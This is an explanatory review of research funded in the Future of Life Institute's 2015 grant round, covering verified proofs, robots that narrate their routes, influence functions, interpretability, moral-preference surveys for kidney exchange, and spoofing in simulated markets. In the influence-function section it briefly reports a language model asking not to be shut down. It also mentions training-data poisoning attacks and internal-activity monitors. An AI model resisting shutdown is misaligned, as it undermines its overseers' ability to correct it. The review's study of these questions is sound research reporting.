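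The small core makes this kind of automation safe to use, no matter how many wrong steps the language model proposes. Platzer's group designed the core for human users and simpler search programs, and it has become more valuable as AI has taken over the search.

KeYmaera X is still in use. Its developers published version 5.1.2 in July 2025, and its website still offers the program with a textbook and tutorials. But Platzer co-wrote both of the recent studies described here that use the program's logic, so they are better evidence that the program has kept improving than that its use has spread.

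As proofs have become easier to produce, plans for using them have also become more ambitious. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, proposed using powerful neural networks to discover algorithms, then deploying those algorithms as verified software in place of the networks. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding open-source tools with which fleets of AI agents could produce verified software and other designs much faster.

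Under these plans, someone still has to write the specification and the model of the world. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025), by Kabra, Laurent and other members of Platzer's circle, studies whether language models can also do part of this work by turning descriptions of motion into formal equations. A mistake at this stage is more dangerous than a mistake in a proof, because KeYmaera X can check that a conclusion follows from the equations but not that the equations describe the real car.

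## Explaining the decisions of robots and trained models

Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon aimed to let people ask robots questions such as why they arrived late. A safety proof can guarantee that a robot stays within its specification, but it does not include the reasons for the robot's behavior. In the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, Veloso argued that people need explanations to trust robots and correct their mistakes.

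The team worked with CoBots, wheeled robots that carry items and escort visitors around the university's buildings. The robots have no arms, so they ask passers-by to press lift buttons. Veloso reported in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017) that they had travelled more than 1,200 kilometres by January 2017. Engineers could reconstruct each trip from detailed logs, but few other people could read them.

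### Telling a route in words

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, described a program that turns a route into an account in plain English. It has three settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Vocabulary | Map coordinates; distances, angles and times; left and right turns; landmarks |
| Locality | Part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one place |
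| Specificity | Amount of detail | One overall statement; one statement per floor; every stretch of the route |

The program labels the route in the chosen vocabulary, discards the parts outside the chosen area and divides the rest into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment.

One route led from office 3201 to office 7416, four floors up. The account that covers the whole route in full detail, using landmarks, begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and goes on to list the lift, a bridge, a kitchen and another corridor. The account that covers only the seventh floor in the least detail, using distances and times, is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

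On 24 test routes, detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest type averaged between 10 and 18. The test confirms that the settings change the accounts, but it does not show that people find them useful.

People are unlikely to choose settings from a menu, so Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) trained the robot to infer them from ordinary requests. They asked 100 people online to imagine that a robot had just reached their office. Each person wrote 12 pairs of requests, one for a particular kind of account and one for a change to it, for a total of 2,400 requests. A classifier then predicted which of the three settings each request referred to and whether the person wanted it high or low. The best version was right 73% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

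The survey may have made the task easier by supplying some of the vocabulary, with questions such as "How would you ask the robot to thoroughly recount its path?" When seven people later made 84 new requests to a CoBot, the classifier identified the intended change only 55% of the time. The participants said the new account matched or almost matched their expectations in 52 cases (62%). Mistakes matter less here than in many other uses of AI because the person can ask again.

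Both papers are on FLI's list, though only the second acknowledges FLI. They fall short of the proposal in one important way, because their accounts describe what the robot did but not why. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) gives the example of a robot that arrives by Fifth Avenue. Naming the street describes the route, and adding that it was the shortest explains why the robot took it.

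Selvaraj's thesis also describes a method meant to explain a neural network that recognised from a camera image which floor CoBot had reached. The method found the parts of the image that most affected the network's output, used a second network to name the objects there, and put the names into a sentence. The sentence can mislead if the first network responded to something else in the same part of the image, such as the colour of the wall behind a chair. The thesis does not acknowledge FLI, so it is best treated as later work.

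Veloso also worked with a German group on a humanoid robot that narrates its kitchen tasks, which Zhu, Perera and colleagues described in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) introduced RONAR, which uses a language model to narrate a robot's experience and helps people recover from the robot's failures more efficiently. A language model can handle much more varied data than CoBot's templates, but it may add events that never happened. The templates avoid this because they use only what is in the log and the map.

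### Daniel Weld's change of subject

Daniel Weld of the University of Washington proposed to build ethical limits into planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Such a program cannot identify a harmful side effect unless someone defines what counts as one. Weld and Oren Etzioni had raised the problem in 1994, when they suggested rules that would forbid a planner to disturb certain things or require it to restore them afterwards.

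The only item by Weld on FLI's web page is a 2016 commentary for the news site GeekWire. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), which Weld wrote with Gagan Bansal, discusses how people can understand and control complex models. It recommends using models that people can understand directly, or explaining a complex model through a simpler approximation.

Earlier research by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows the value of a readable model. In their medical data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Doctors can find and remove a rule based on this pattern if the model is simple enough to read.

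*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, by Bansal and Weld, uses "unknown unknowns" to mean inputs on which a model is confident but wrong. (Dietterich's project used the term more broadly, for anything a model leaves out.) Earlier work had valued each discovered mistake separately, so a search could score highly by finding 50 nearly identical ones. Bansal and Weld instead scored a set of mistakes by how well it represented the inputs the model was likely to receive. If a model that reads road signs fails both at night and in snow, one example of each scores higher than two from the same night. Their search method did better than earlier ones on four datasets.

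FLI's grant probably paid for some of this research, since both papers had appeared by August 2018, when FLI's longest grants ended. The US National Science Foundation also sponsored the paper on unknown unknowns. Both papers could help people notice a model's faults, but neither provides the ethical limits on planning that Weld had proposed.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Another way to explain a prediction is to find the training examples responsible for it. An engineer could delete one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but repeating this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the change without retraining. They thank FLI for a "Future of Life Research Award", and the paper is on FLI's 2017 list, so it is an output of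 Percy Liang's grant, as is the work on unfamiliar conditions.

Suppose a model has n training examples, z is one of them and t is a test example. If L is the loss, then

change in L(t) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) measure how sensitive the losses on the training example z and the test example t are to each of the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and therefore how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. If the result is positive, removing z would make the prediction worse.

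For example, suppose a courier uses a model with one parameter, θ, which predicts that every delivery will take θ minutes. The loss for a delivery of x minutes is ½(x − θ)². Over 100 deliveries, the best θ is the average time, 30 minutes. One of these deliveries took 130 minutes. Its gradient is 30 − 130 = −100 and H is 1, so removing it should change θ by about −100/100 = −1 minute, to 29. The true new average is 28.99 minutes.

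If a new delivery takes 25 minutes, its loss is 12.5 and its gradient is 30 − 25 = 5. The formula predicts that removing the slow delivery would change this loss by (1/100) × 5 × (−100) = −5, to 7.5. The true figure is about 7.96, slightly different because the formula approximates the loss as a straight line near the current θ.

For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using methods that calculate only its product with a given vector. They calculated H⁻¹∇L(t), the step that takes the most computation, once for each test example and then combined the result with every training example's gradient.

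They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a simple model of handwritten digits, the predicted and true changes matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was still 0.86.

The most practical experiment involved a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made mistakes about many other children. The cause was hard to identify from the model's parameters, since 14 of its 127 features had more weight than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then calculated how much each training patient influenced one of these mistakes, and found that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

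Influence also helped to find mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data. Koh and Liang used it to attack a model that distinguished dogs from fish, by making invisible changes to its training images. Altering one image reversed the model's answer on 57% of the test images it had previously got right, and altering ten reversed all but one. They attacked each test image separately and retrained only the network's last layer, so the result does not show that attacks on a whole network are equally easy.

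### Fragile estimates and large language models

The neural network in the retraining test had only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The formula assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it. A deep network's loss has many low points, training usually stops before reaching one, and retraining may lead toward a different one.

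*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) gave a more encouraging account of the same failure. For neural networks, the formula poorly estimates the effect of retraining from scratch, which is what Koh and Liang had asked about. But it gives a good estimate of what would happen if engineers started from the trained network and reduced one example's influence while keeping the network's other predictions nearly the same. This estimate can still identify important examples.

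*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied the method to language, using it to trace a text classifier's predictions back to its training data and to look for misleading patterns in that data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating H.

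In one test, a model answered with a request not to be shut down. For a smaller model, the most influential training passages mainly shared words with that answer. For the largest, they were more often about machines with human feelings or a wish to survive. This suggests that larger models draw on more abstract patterns, though it does not show whether the model wished to survive. The study also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

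In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) searched all the training text of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their influence method was better than keyword search at finding passages that affected the model's answers but worse at finding passages that stated the relevant fact, so influence is a poor way to choose which passage to cite.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came closer to the original goal. Its method works backwards through every step of a particular training run to estimate how repeating the run without some of the data would change the result. Its estimates are much more accurate than those of earlier methods, but they require a lot of computation because each prediction needs its own pass back through training.

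### Reading a network's internals

None of these methods shows what a trained network computes to reach its answer. CoBot's choice of route is much easier to explain, because engineers wrote the planner and its log refers to places people can name. Engineers can also record everything that happens inside a neural network, but the record consists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Their field was a small part of the 2015 round, though the Future of Life Institute reports that MIRI hosted a two-day workshop on it in May 2016.

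Asking a language model to explain itself is not a reliable way to learn how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates other text, rather than building it from a log as CoBot's program does.

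Researchers can test their explanations of a network by changing its internal activity. When the same team asked the network for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features that represented Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This experiment is much better evidence for an explanation than its plausibility alone, but the team's methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

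Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* has since announced that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain networks fully, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text, by contrast, was going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools put a network's activity into words, roughly as Veloso's program did for CoBot, but their users have no equivalent of CoBot's map of named rooms to check the account against.

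## Studies of human moral judgement for use in machines

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, led a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others to build moral judgement into AI systems. Most such systems compare actions only by their consequences. In the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, the team pointed out that people also consider rights, roles, promises and motives. For example, most people think it wrong to take a healthy patient's organs, even to save five others.

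*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), which acknowledges the grant, describes two ways to take account of such factors. One extends game theory, and the other learns from people's judgements of particular cases.

### Obligations in game theory

The trust game shows what standard game theory leaves out. Player 1 has $100 and may hand over any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to player 2, who may return some of it. If player 1 hands over $50, player 2 receives $150 and might return $75, which leaves player 1 with $125.

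A player 2 who cares only about money returns nothing. Player 1 can predict this, so under standard theory player 1 should hand over nothing. Real people usually give money in both roles, probably because many think it wrong to exploit someone who has trusted them.

Ordinary altruism is easy to add to the theory, since player 2 can place some value on player 1's money. But what player 2 owes depends on what player 1 has already done. In 2008 Conitzer and two co-authors had proposed solving the game, adjusting the players' preferences based on the solution, and solving it again. In the first solution, player 1 keeps the $100. Player 2 then wants player 1 to end up with at least that much, provided player 2 does no worse than before. Player 1 can now safely hand over all $100, and player 2 can return $100 and keep $200.

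This method worked only for two players who could see everything that had happened. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016), the team had since worked on a justification from basic axioms and on a fast algorithm, and planned to test such ideas on people playing the trust game online.

Other moral distinctions do not appear in a game's structure. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another. Both choices lead to one death, so game theory treats them as equivalent, though many people think diverting the train is worse. Conitzer and colleagues suggested labelling one option at each decision as passive. They offered no comparable method for rights or roles.

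### Learning from labelled cases

In the second approach, researchers describe each case by a list of features, ask people which action is right, and train a program to predict their answers. For a self-driving car, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. Researchers can combine the two approaches by using a verdict from game theory as another feature.

In an early test on existing survey data, the team's best program predicted how wrong people would rate an action, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 55% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Always guessing the most common rating would be harder to beat, but Kumar gives no figure for it.

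### The kidney exchange study

The project's most complete experiment concerned kidney patients whose bodies would reject a kidney from their willing donor. Two such patients can sometimes swap donors, and longer cycles are possible. In several countries, computers choose the swaps because there are too many combinations for people to check. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) studied how the computer should choose between sets of swaps that would help the same number of patients. They thank FLI for supporting Conitzer's project, so the study is an output of the round.

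They first asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular attribute to include (80 for, 10 against), although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health affected by behaviour, such as drug use, was second (53 to 5), and general health was third (44 to 9). Having dependents was far behind (18 to 5), so the team kept only the first three.

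Each attribute had two values, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people saw every pair and chose which patient should receive a single kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problems | Times chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
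| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use for human comparisons, with a patient's score p in place of e^R. The chance that a person chooses patient i over patient j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If both are otherwise healthy, a 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.103 and a 70-year-old who rarely drank scores 0.070, so the model predicts that about 60% of people would choose the younger patient.

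Suppose these two patients have blood type B and donors of type A, and a third patient has type A and a donor of type B. The third patient can swap with either of them but not both, so two people will receive kidneys whichever swap the computer chooses. The standard program's choice depends on accidental details of the software. The adapted program adds up the patients' scores for each swap and chooses the one that includes the 30-year-old.

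The program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set with the highest total score among those that achieve it. Three patients with the lowest score therefore still come before two with the highest. Freedman and colleagues imposed this rule because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each program. Both programs matched about 62% of pairs. The standard program matched every kind of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The other pairs had plenty of chances to be matched under both programs.

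When the team replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed. This is reassuring, because a Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people choose a patient, not how much more they value that patient's life. The top score is more than four times the second because about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, though they might all think the difference between the two was small.

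However, it also means a slim majority has the same effect as a large one. About 40% of people would choose the 70-year-old in the example, but the 30-year-old wins every such tie.

Freedman and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores. A real exchange would need finer categories than "30" and "70", medical advice on matters such as cancer prognosis, and the involvement of patients, donors and hospital staff. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which cites the kidney study, applies a similar approach to heart transplants.

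### Ethical limits, driverless cars and moral concepts

Francesca Rossi, of the University of Padova and IBM, studied decisions that people and machines make together. Voting rules can combine everyone's preferences, but the result may be unethical. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), Greene, Rossi and colleagues therefore proposed combining preferences with ethical principles from the start. Some principles would be hard constraints that rule an option out, while others would be soft constraints that a good enough overall result could override. When outcomes are uncertain, a further constraint would limit the probability of breaking a basic rule.

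The paper, which FLI lists as an output, sets out a plan for such a system and explains why it would be difficult to carry out. The rule "Don't kill" does not specify any physical movements, so a robot would have to understand which of its movements would kill somebody in a given situation.

Rossi's January 2017 slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, listed the more specific idea of measuring morality as a distance between two orderings. If a driver ranks three routes A, B, C and an ethical principle ranks them B, A, C, the rankings disagree on one of the three pairs. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* develops such a measure and uses it to check whether a person's preferences are close enough to the ethical priorities. In its experiments, following the priorities did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's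 own standards. FLI's support for this paper is unconfirmed, so it is best treated as later work.

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist on Rossi's team, wrote a short article for *Science* called "Our driverless dilemma". The same issue carried a survey by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016), *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that always protect their passengers. They also opposed laws that would require cars to sacrifice passengers in this way.

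Revathi Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* that Greene, in an article, pointed out that manufacturers have little incentive to be open about such choices. The survey results suggest this is because a company would lose either customers or public approval by announcing its policy. Greene also expected the problem to change once cars act as a coordinated system. People gave different answers as citizens and as customers, which makes it difficult to teach machines from surveys.

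Kaj Sotala's project addressed an earlier step, how a machine could learn concepts such as rights and well-being. To respect these, a machine needs roughly the same concepts of them as people have, but nobody can define the concepts exactly. Sotala's abstract in *My new paper* suggests that the brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of mechanisms, so a machine with similar mechanisms might learn similar concepts. The project planned to test this with neural networks.

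Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists no publications from the grant. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* gives the organisation that held the grant as one of the author's two affiliations, which suggests but does not prove a connection to the grant. It argues that preferences are an inadequate definition of human values, and instead defines values through how the brain learns what is rewarding. Rane, Bruna and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment*, have since argued that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. Their argument closely resembles Sotala's, but this is not evidence that they got the idea from Sotala.

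### Whether people give the same answer twice

Surveys like the kidney study usually question each person once. If people would answer differently the next day, it is unclear what a machine has learned from their answers. Members of the Duke team later tested whether people's answers change over time.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when the choice was easy. Across both studies, participants departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time.

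In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The average rate of changed answers ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but completed too few sessions to be included. If the people who dropped out were less careful, the true rate could be higher.

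They also fitted a simple model to each person's 60 answers from each session. It gives every patient feature a weight and adds up the results, so that

log(odds of choosing A over B) = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value).

A person's models agreed less with one another as the time between sessions grew. Estimating eight weights from only sixty answers makes some disagreement inevitable, but the small sample alone would not make the disagreement increase over time. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

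Random changes in people's choices largely cancel out in a big sample, which is a reasonable defence of the kidney study because it needed only to rank eight patients. Changes in a consistent direction do not cancel out. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. A machine should probably follow a change of mind that comes from further thought and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but researchers cannot tell the two apart from the choices alone.

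Asking people for their reasons may help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers showed people three pairs of kidney patients and encouraged them to explain each choice. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses the data from Boerstler's study to look for models closer to how people decide.

### Whether a survey can justify a decision

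Even perfectly stable answers may be wrong, and a machine trained on them could preserve the mistakes. Conitzer has pointed out that the same surveys a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist results, and that people a century from now may condemn how we treat animals.

Conitzer and colleagues replied that such a machine might still be morally better than any one person, because combining many views removes individual errors. A learning program can also reject some of the judgements it was trained on if they do not fit the general pattern. These are good replies to the problem of individual error, but they do not work for a prejudice that most people share, because it would be part of the general pattern.

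In the kidney study, Freedman and colleagues guarded against bias by first asking people which attributes should count. Most people did not consider race acceptable, so the program did not use it. The researchers acknowledged that subtler bias could remain. An attribute such as the hours a patient will be able to work, which Keswani's study included, might favour some groups over others even though it does not refer to them directly.

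Describing people's moral judgements also does not justify them. Most people would favour a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, but that does not show that a hospital should. Freedman and colleagues answered that programming a machine with a moral theory instead requires choosing among theories that philosophers still dispute. Committees already set priorities in kidney exchanges, often in an ad hoc and opaque way, whereas a survey at least makes the basis for the priorities public.

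That is a good argument against secret priorities, but a weaker one against a lottery, which would give tied patients equal chances and could be just as public. People taking the survey had to choose one of the two patients and could not opt for a lottery. The results therefore show whom people would favour if they had to favour someone, but not whether they think anyone should be favoured.

### Combining conflicting judgements

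Averages also conceal disagreement. In one of Boerstler's pairs, one patient would gain 10 years of life and supported an elderly relative, while the other would gain 20 years and had no dependents, among other differences. The answers split 53% to 47%, but individuals gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people who consistently disagreed with one another rather than from individual uncertainty, and a single average score represents neither side.

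The Duke team had anticipated this in 2017 and suggested either building a model of each person's moral views and letting the models vote, or using only the values that everybody shares. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the team's survey data to account for differences between people.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, shows why the voting rule matters. Suppose nine people rank three possible answers from a chatbot:

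| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. But if people vote on each pair, B wins, beating A 5 to 4 and C 6 to 3. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all these comparisons would also give B the highest score, even though the fewest people rank B first. Training on human feedback therefore already uses a voting rule, though developers may not have chosen it for that reason.

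In 2024 Conitzer and others proposed choosing the rule deliberately. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argued that disagreement will never disappear, so the aim should be to combine diverse feedback in a principled way instead of searching for one true preference. They called the approach reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. This later work extends the 2017 suggestion and shares an author with it.

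Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, surveys the research that now treats human feedback in this way. One concern is that standard training can give too little weight to minorities, a problem that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also discusses. Theorems about elections do not transfer directly, because training chooses among an enormous number of possible settings for a model's parameters rather than a short list of candidates, and because the answers that people compare change as the model learns.

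According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), developers who train AI on human feedback still rarely use voting rules from social choice theory, and resolve disagreement between raters only implicitly.

Language models have made the question more pressing. In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues had to reduce each dilemma to a list of features because programs could not understand one described in ordinary words. Language models can. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares their choices in kidney dilemmas with people's, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines whether the models show the same disagreement and indecision as people or converge on priorities of their own. If hospitals everywhere consulted the same few models, even a small bias towards one kind of patient could affect many decisions.

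## Simulated markets and economic models

In financial markets, many programs already respond to one another's decisions, often faster than a person could intervene. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Uday Rajan, a finance professor there, studied how such programs might destabilise markets. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) gives the example of Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software sent out millions of bad orders.

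Knight's loss was an accident, but Wellman also worried that a program built to make money might learn to manipulate prices without being told to. In *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, Wellman and Rajan (2017) argued that as trading programs take more initiative, they need clearer legal and ethical limits and better enforcement. The paper credits the FLI grant.

The team's simulations dealt with spoofing, the practice of placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The United States outlawed it in 2010. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation. Before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, a trillion-dollar fall from which share prices quickly recovered, Sarao's program allegedly placed about $200 million of orders and changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Researchers have since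 questioned whether these orders caused the crash.

### The order book and its traders

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market for a single security. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) added possible remedies in a longer study with the same main title.

A trader in this market submits a limit order, which gives the highest price at which they will buy or the lowest at which they will sell. Unmatched orders wait in the order book, which everyone can see. If the highest waiting offer to buy (the best bid) is 100 and the lowest offer to sell is 104, a new buyer who offers 104 trades immediately, while one who offers 102 waits.

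Each simulation had 28 or 65 ordinary traders and lasted 10,000 time steps. A trader arrived about once every 200 steps, cancelled any old order and placed a new one for a single unit. The security's underlying value r drifted back towards 100,000 after each random shock:

rₜ = 0.05 × 100,000 + 0.95 × rₜ₋₁ + shock.

Traders saw only a noisy estimate of this value. They also had private reasons to want more or fewer units, so they could gain by trading with one another.

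Some traders used "zero intelligence" strategies. They estimated what a unit was worth to them and demanded a random amount of profit. They ignored the order book, except that some would accept the best available price if it gave them enough of that profit.

Others used heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely a price is to be accepted. For a buyer who is considering a bid of P,

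estimated chance = (S + A)/(S + A + R).

Here S is the number of successful bids at P or lower, A is the number of offers to sell at P or lower, and R is the number of rejected bids at P or higher. The learner picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is this chance times the profit at that price.

### Searching for stable mixes of strategies

A strategy's profit depends on what the other traders do, so the team looked for Nash equilibria, in which no trader can gain by changing only its own strategy. They gave traders a choice of seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning ones. With 28 traders, there are about 473 million ways to distribute these strategies, far too many to simulate.

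They therefore approximated the market with a four-player game, which has only 1,001 combinations. To estimate what a strategy earns against three others, they simulated one trader using it and divided the other 27 into three groups of nine, one for each of the other strategies. They averaged the profits over thousands of runs.

The search began with every trader using the same strategy. If a trader could do better by switching, the team added the new strategy and calculated a new equilibrium mix. They stopped when no available switch helped. The method can miss equilibria, and those it finds might not hold if traders could use strategies outside the list of eleven.

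The team repeated the search in nine kinds of market, which differed in the size of shocks and the amount of noise in traders' estimates. Without spoofing, some traders used learning strategies in most of these markets. Learning usually brought prices closer to the underlying value and increased the total gains from trade. In the calmest market with 28 traders and accurate estimates, traders achieved 92% of the possible gains when the team allowed only zero-intelligence strategies, and about 99% when it also allowed learning strategies.

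### How a false order moves the price

The simulated spoofer places an order to buy 200 units at one price step below the best bid. Ordinary traders sell one unit at a time and always trade with the best bid first. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer instantly moves its order, so it never has to buy anything.

Small, invented numbers can illustrate the effect on a learner. Suppose a unit is worth 110 to a buyer, the best bid is 100, and the buyer is choosing between bids of 98 and 102. The spoofer has had an order for 200 units at 99 in the book for 20 steps. The learning rule treats an order as fully rejected only after 200 steps, so each of these units counts as a tenth of a rejection. If the learner counts every unit separately, the order adds 20 rejections in total.

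| Bid | Chance without spoofing | Expected gain | Chance with spoofing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 6/(6 + 4) = 60% | 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 | 6/(6 + 24) = 20% | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 |
| 102 | 8/(8 + 2) = 80% | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 8/(8 + 2) = 80% | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 |

The buyer would have bid 98 but now bids 102 because bids near 99 appear to be failing. If a seller accepts, the next learner may treat the trade at 102 as further evidence of demand.

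To measure the effect of spoofing, Wang and Wellman ran each market twice with the same arrivals, private values and information, and added a spoofer to one run. Prices rose in every market that contained learners, by at most tens of units on a security worth about 100,000. The rises were larger with 28 traders than with 65. They tended to keep growing where learners were the majority and to fade where zero-intelligence traders were the majority.

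In the 28-trader markets, learners as a group lost 184 on average and zero-intelligence traders gained 19, a net loss of about 1% of the total gains from trade. In the 65-trader markets, learners lost 238 and zero-intelligence traders gained 40.

The spoofer gained little from spoofing. One version bought a unit cheaply, pushed the price up by spoofing and then sold. Its average profit in the smaller markets was 206.1, compared with 201.8 for the same strategy without spoofing. In the larger markets the figures were 50.5 and 46.3. These small gains are weak evidence about the profits of real spoofers, who can trade far more than one unit.

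When the team let traders change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer used learning, but some still did in most markets. In the calm market described above, the share of learners fell from about 90% to 78%, and traders still achieved 98% of the possible gains. Learning was therefore worth the risk of being misled. Losses were largest where traders stopped learning. In one volatile market with 65 traders, the only equilibrium the team found with a spoofer had no learners, and the gains from trade were about 5% lower than without the spoofer.

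### Hiding prices and changing strategies

Catching individual spoofers is difficult because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and that half of all orders lasted less than a second. Some economists have proposed a fee for cancelling, but the fee could also discourage traders who help the market by constantly updating their offers.

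The team instead tested "cloaking", in which the exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the order book. A spoofer then has to place its order further from the best bid, where it has less influence, and cannot see how many real orders protect it. Cloaking also hides information from honest traders that learn from the order book.

In a market with moderate shocks, hiding one price level removed spoofing from three of the four equilibria and raised ordinary traders' gains by less than 1%. Hiding one level did not help in the most volatile market. Hiding four levels there ended learning altogether and left ordinary traders about 5% worse off than with spoofing and a fully visible order book. A spoofer could try to discover the hidden prices with small test orders, but the effort and the risk of accidental purchases outweighed the benefit.

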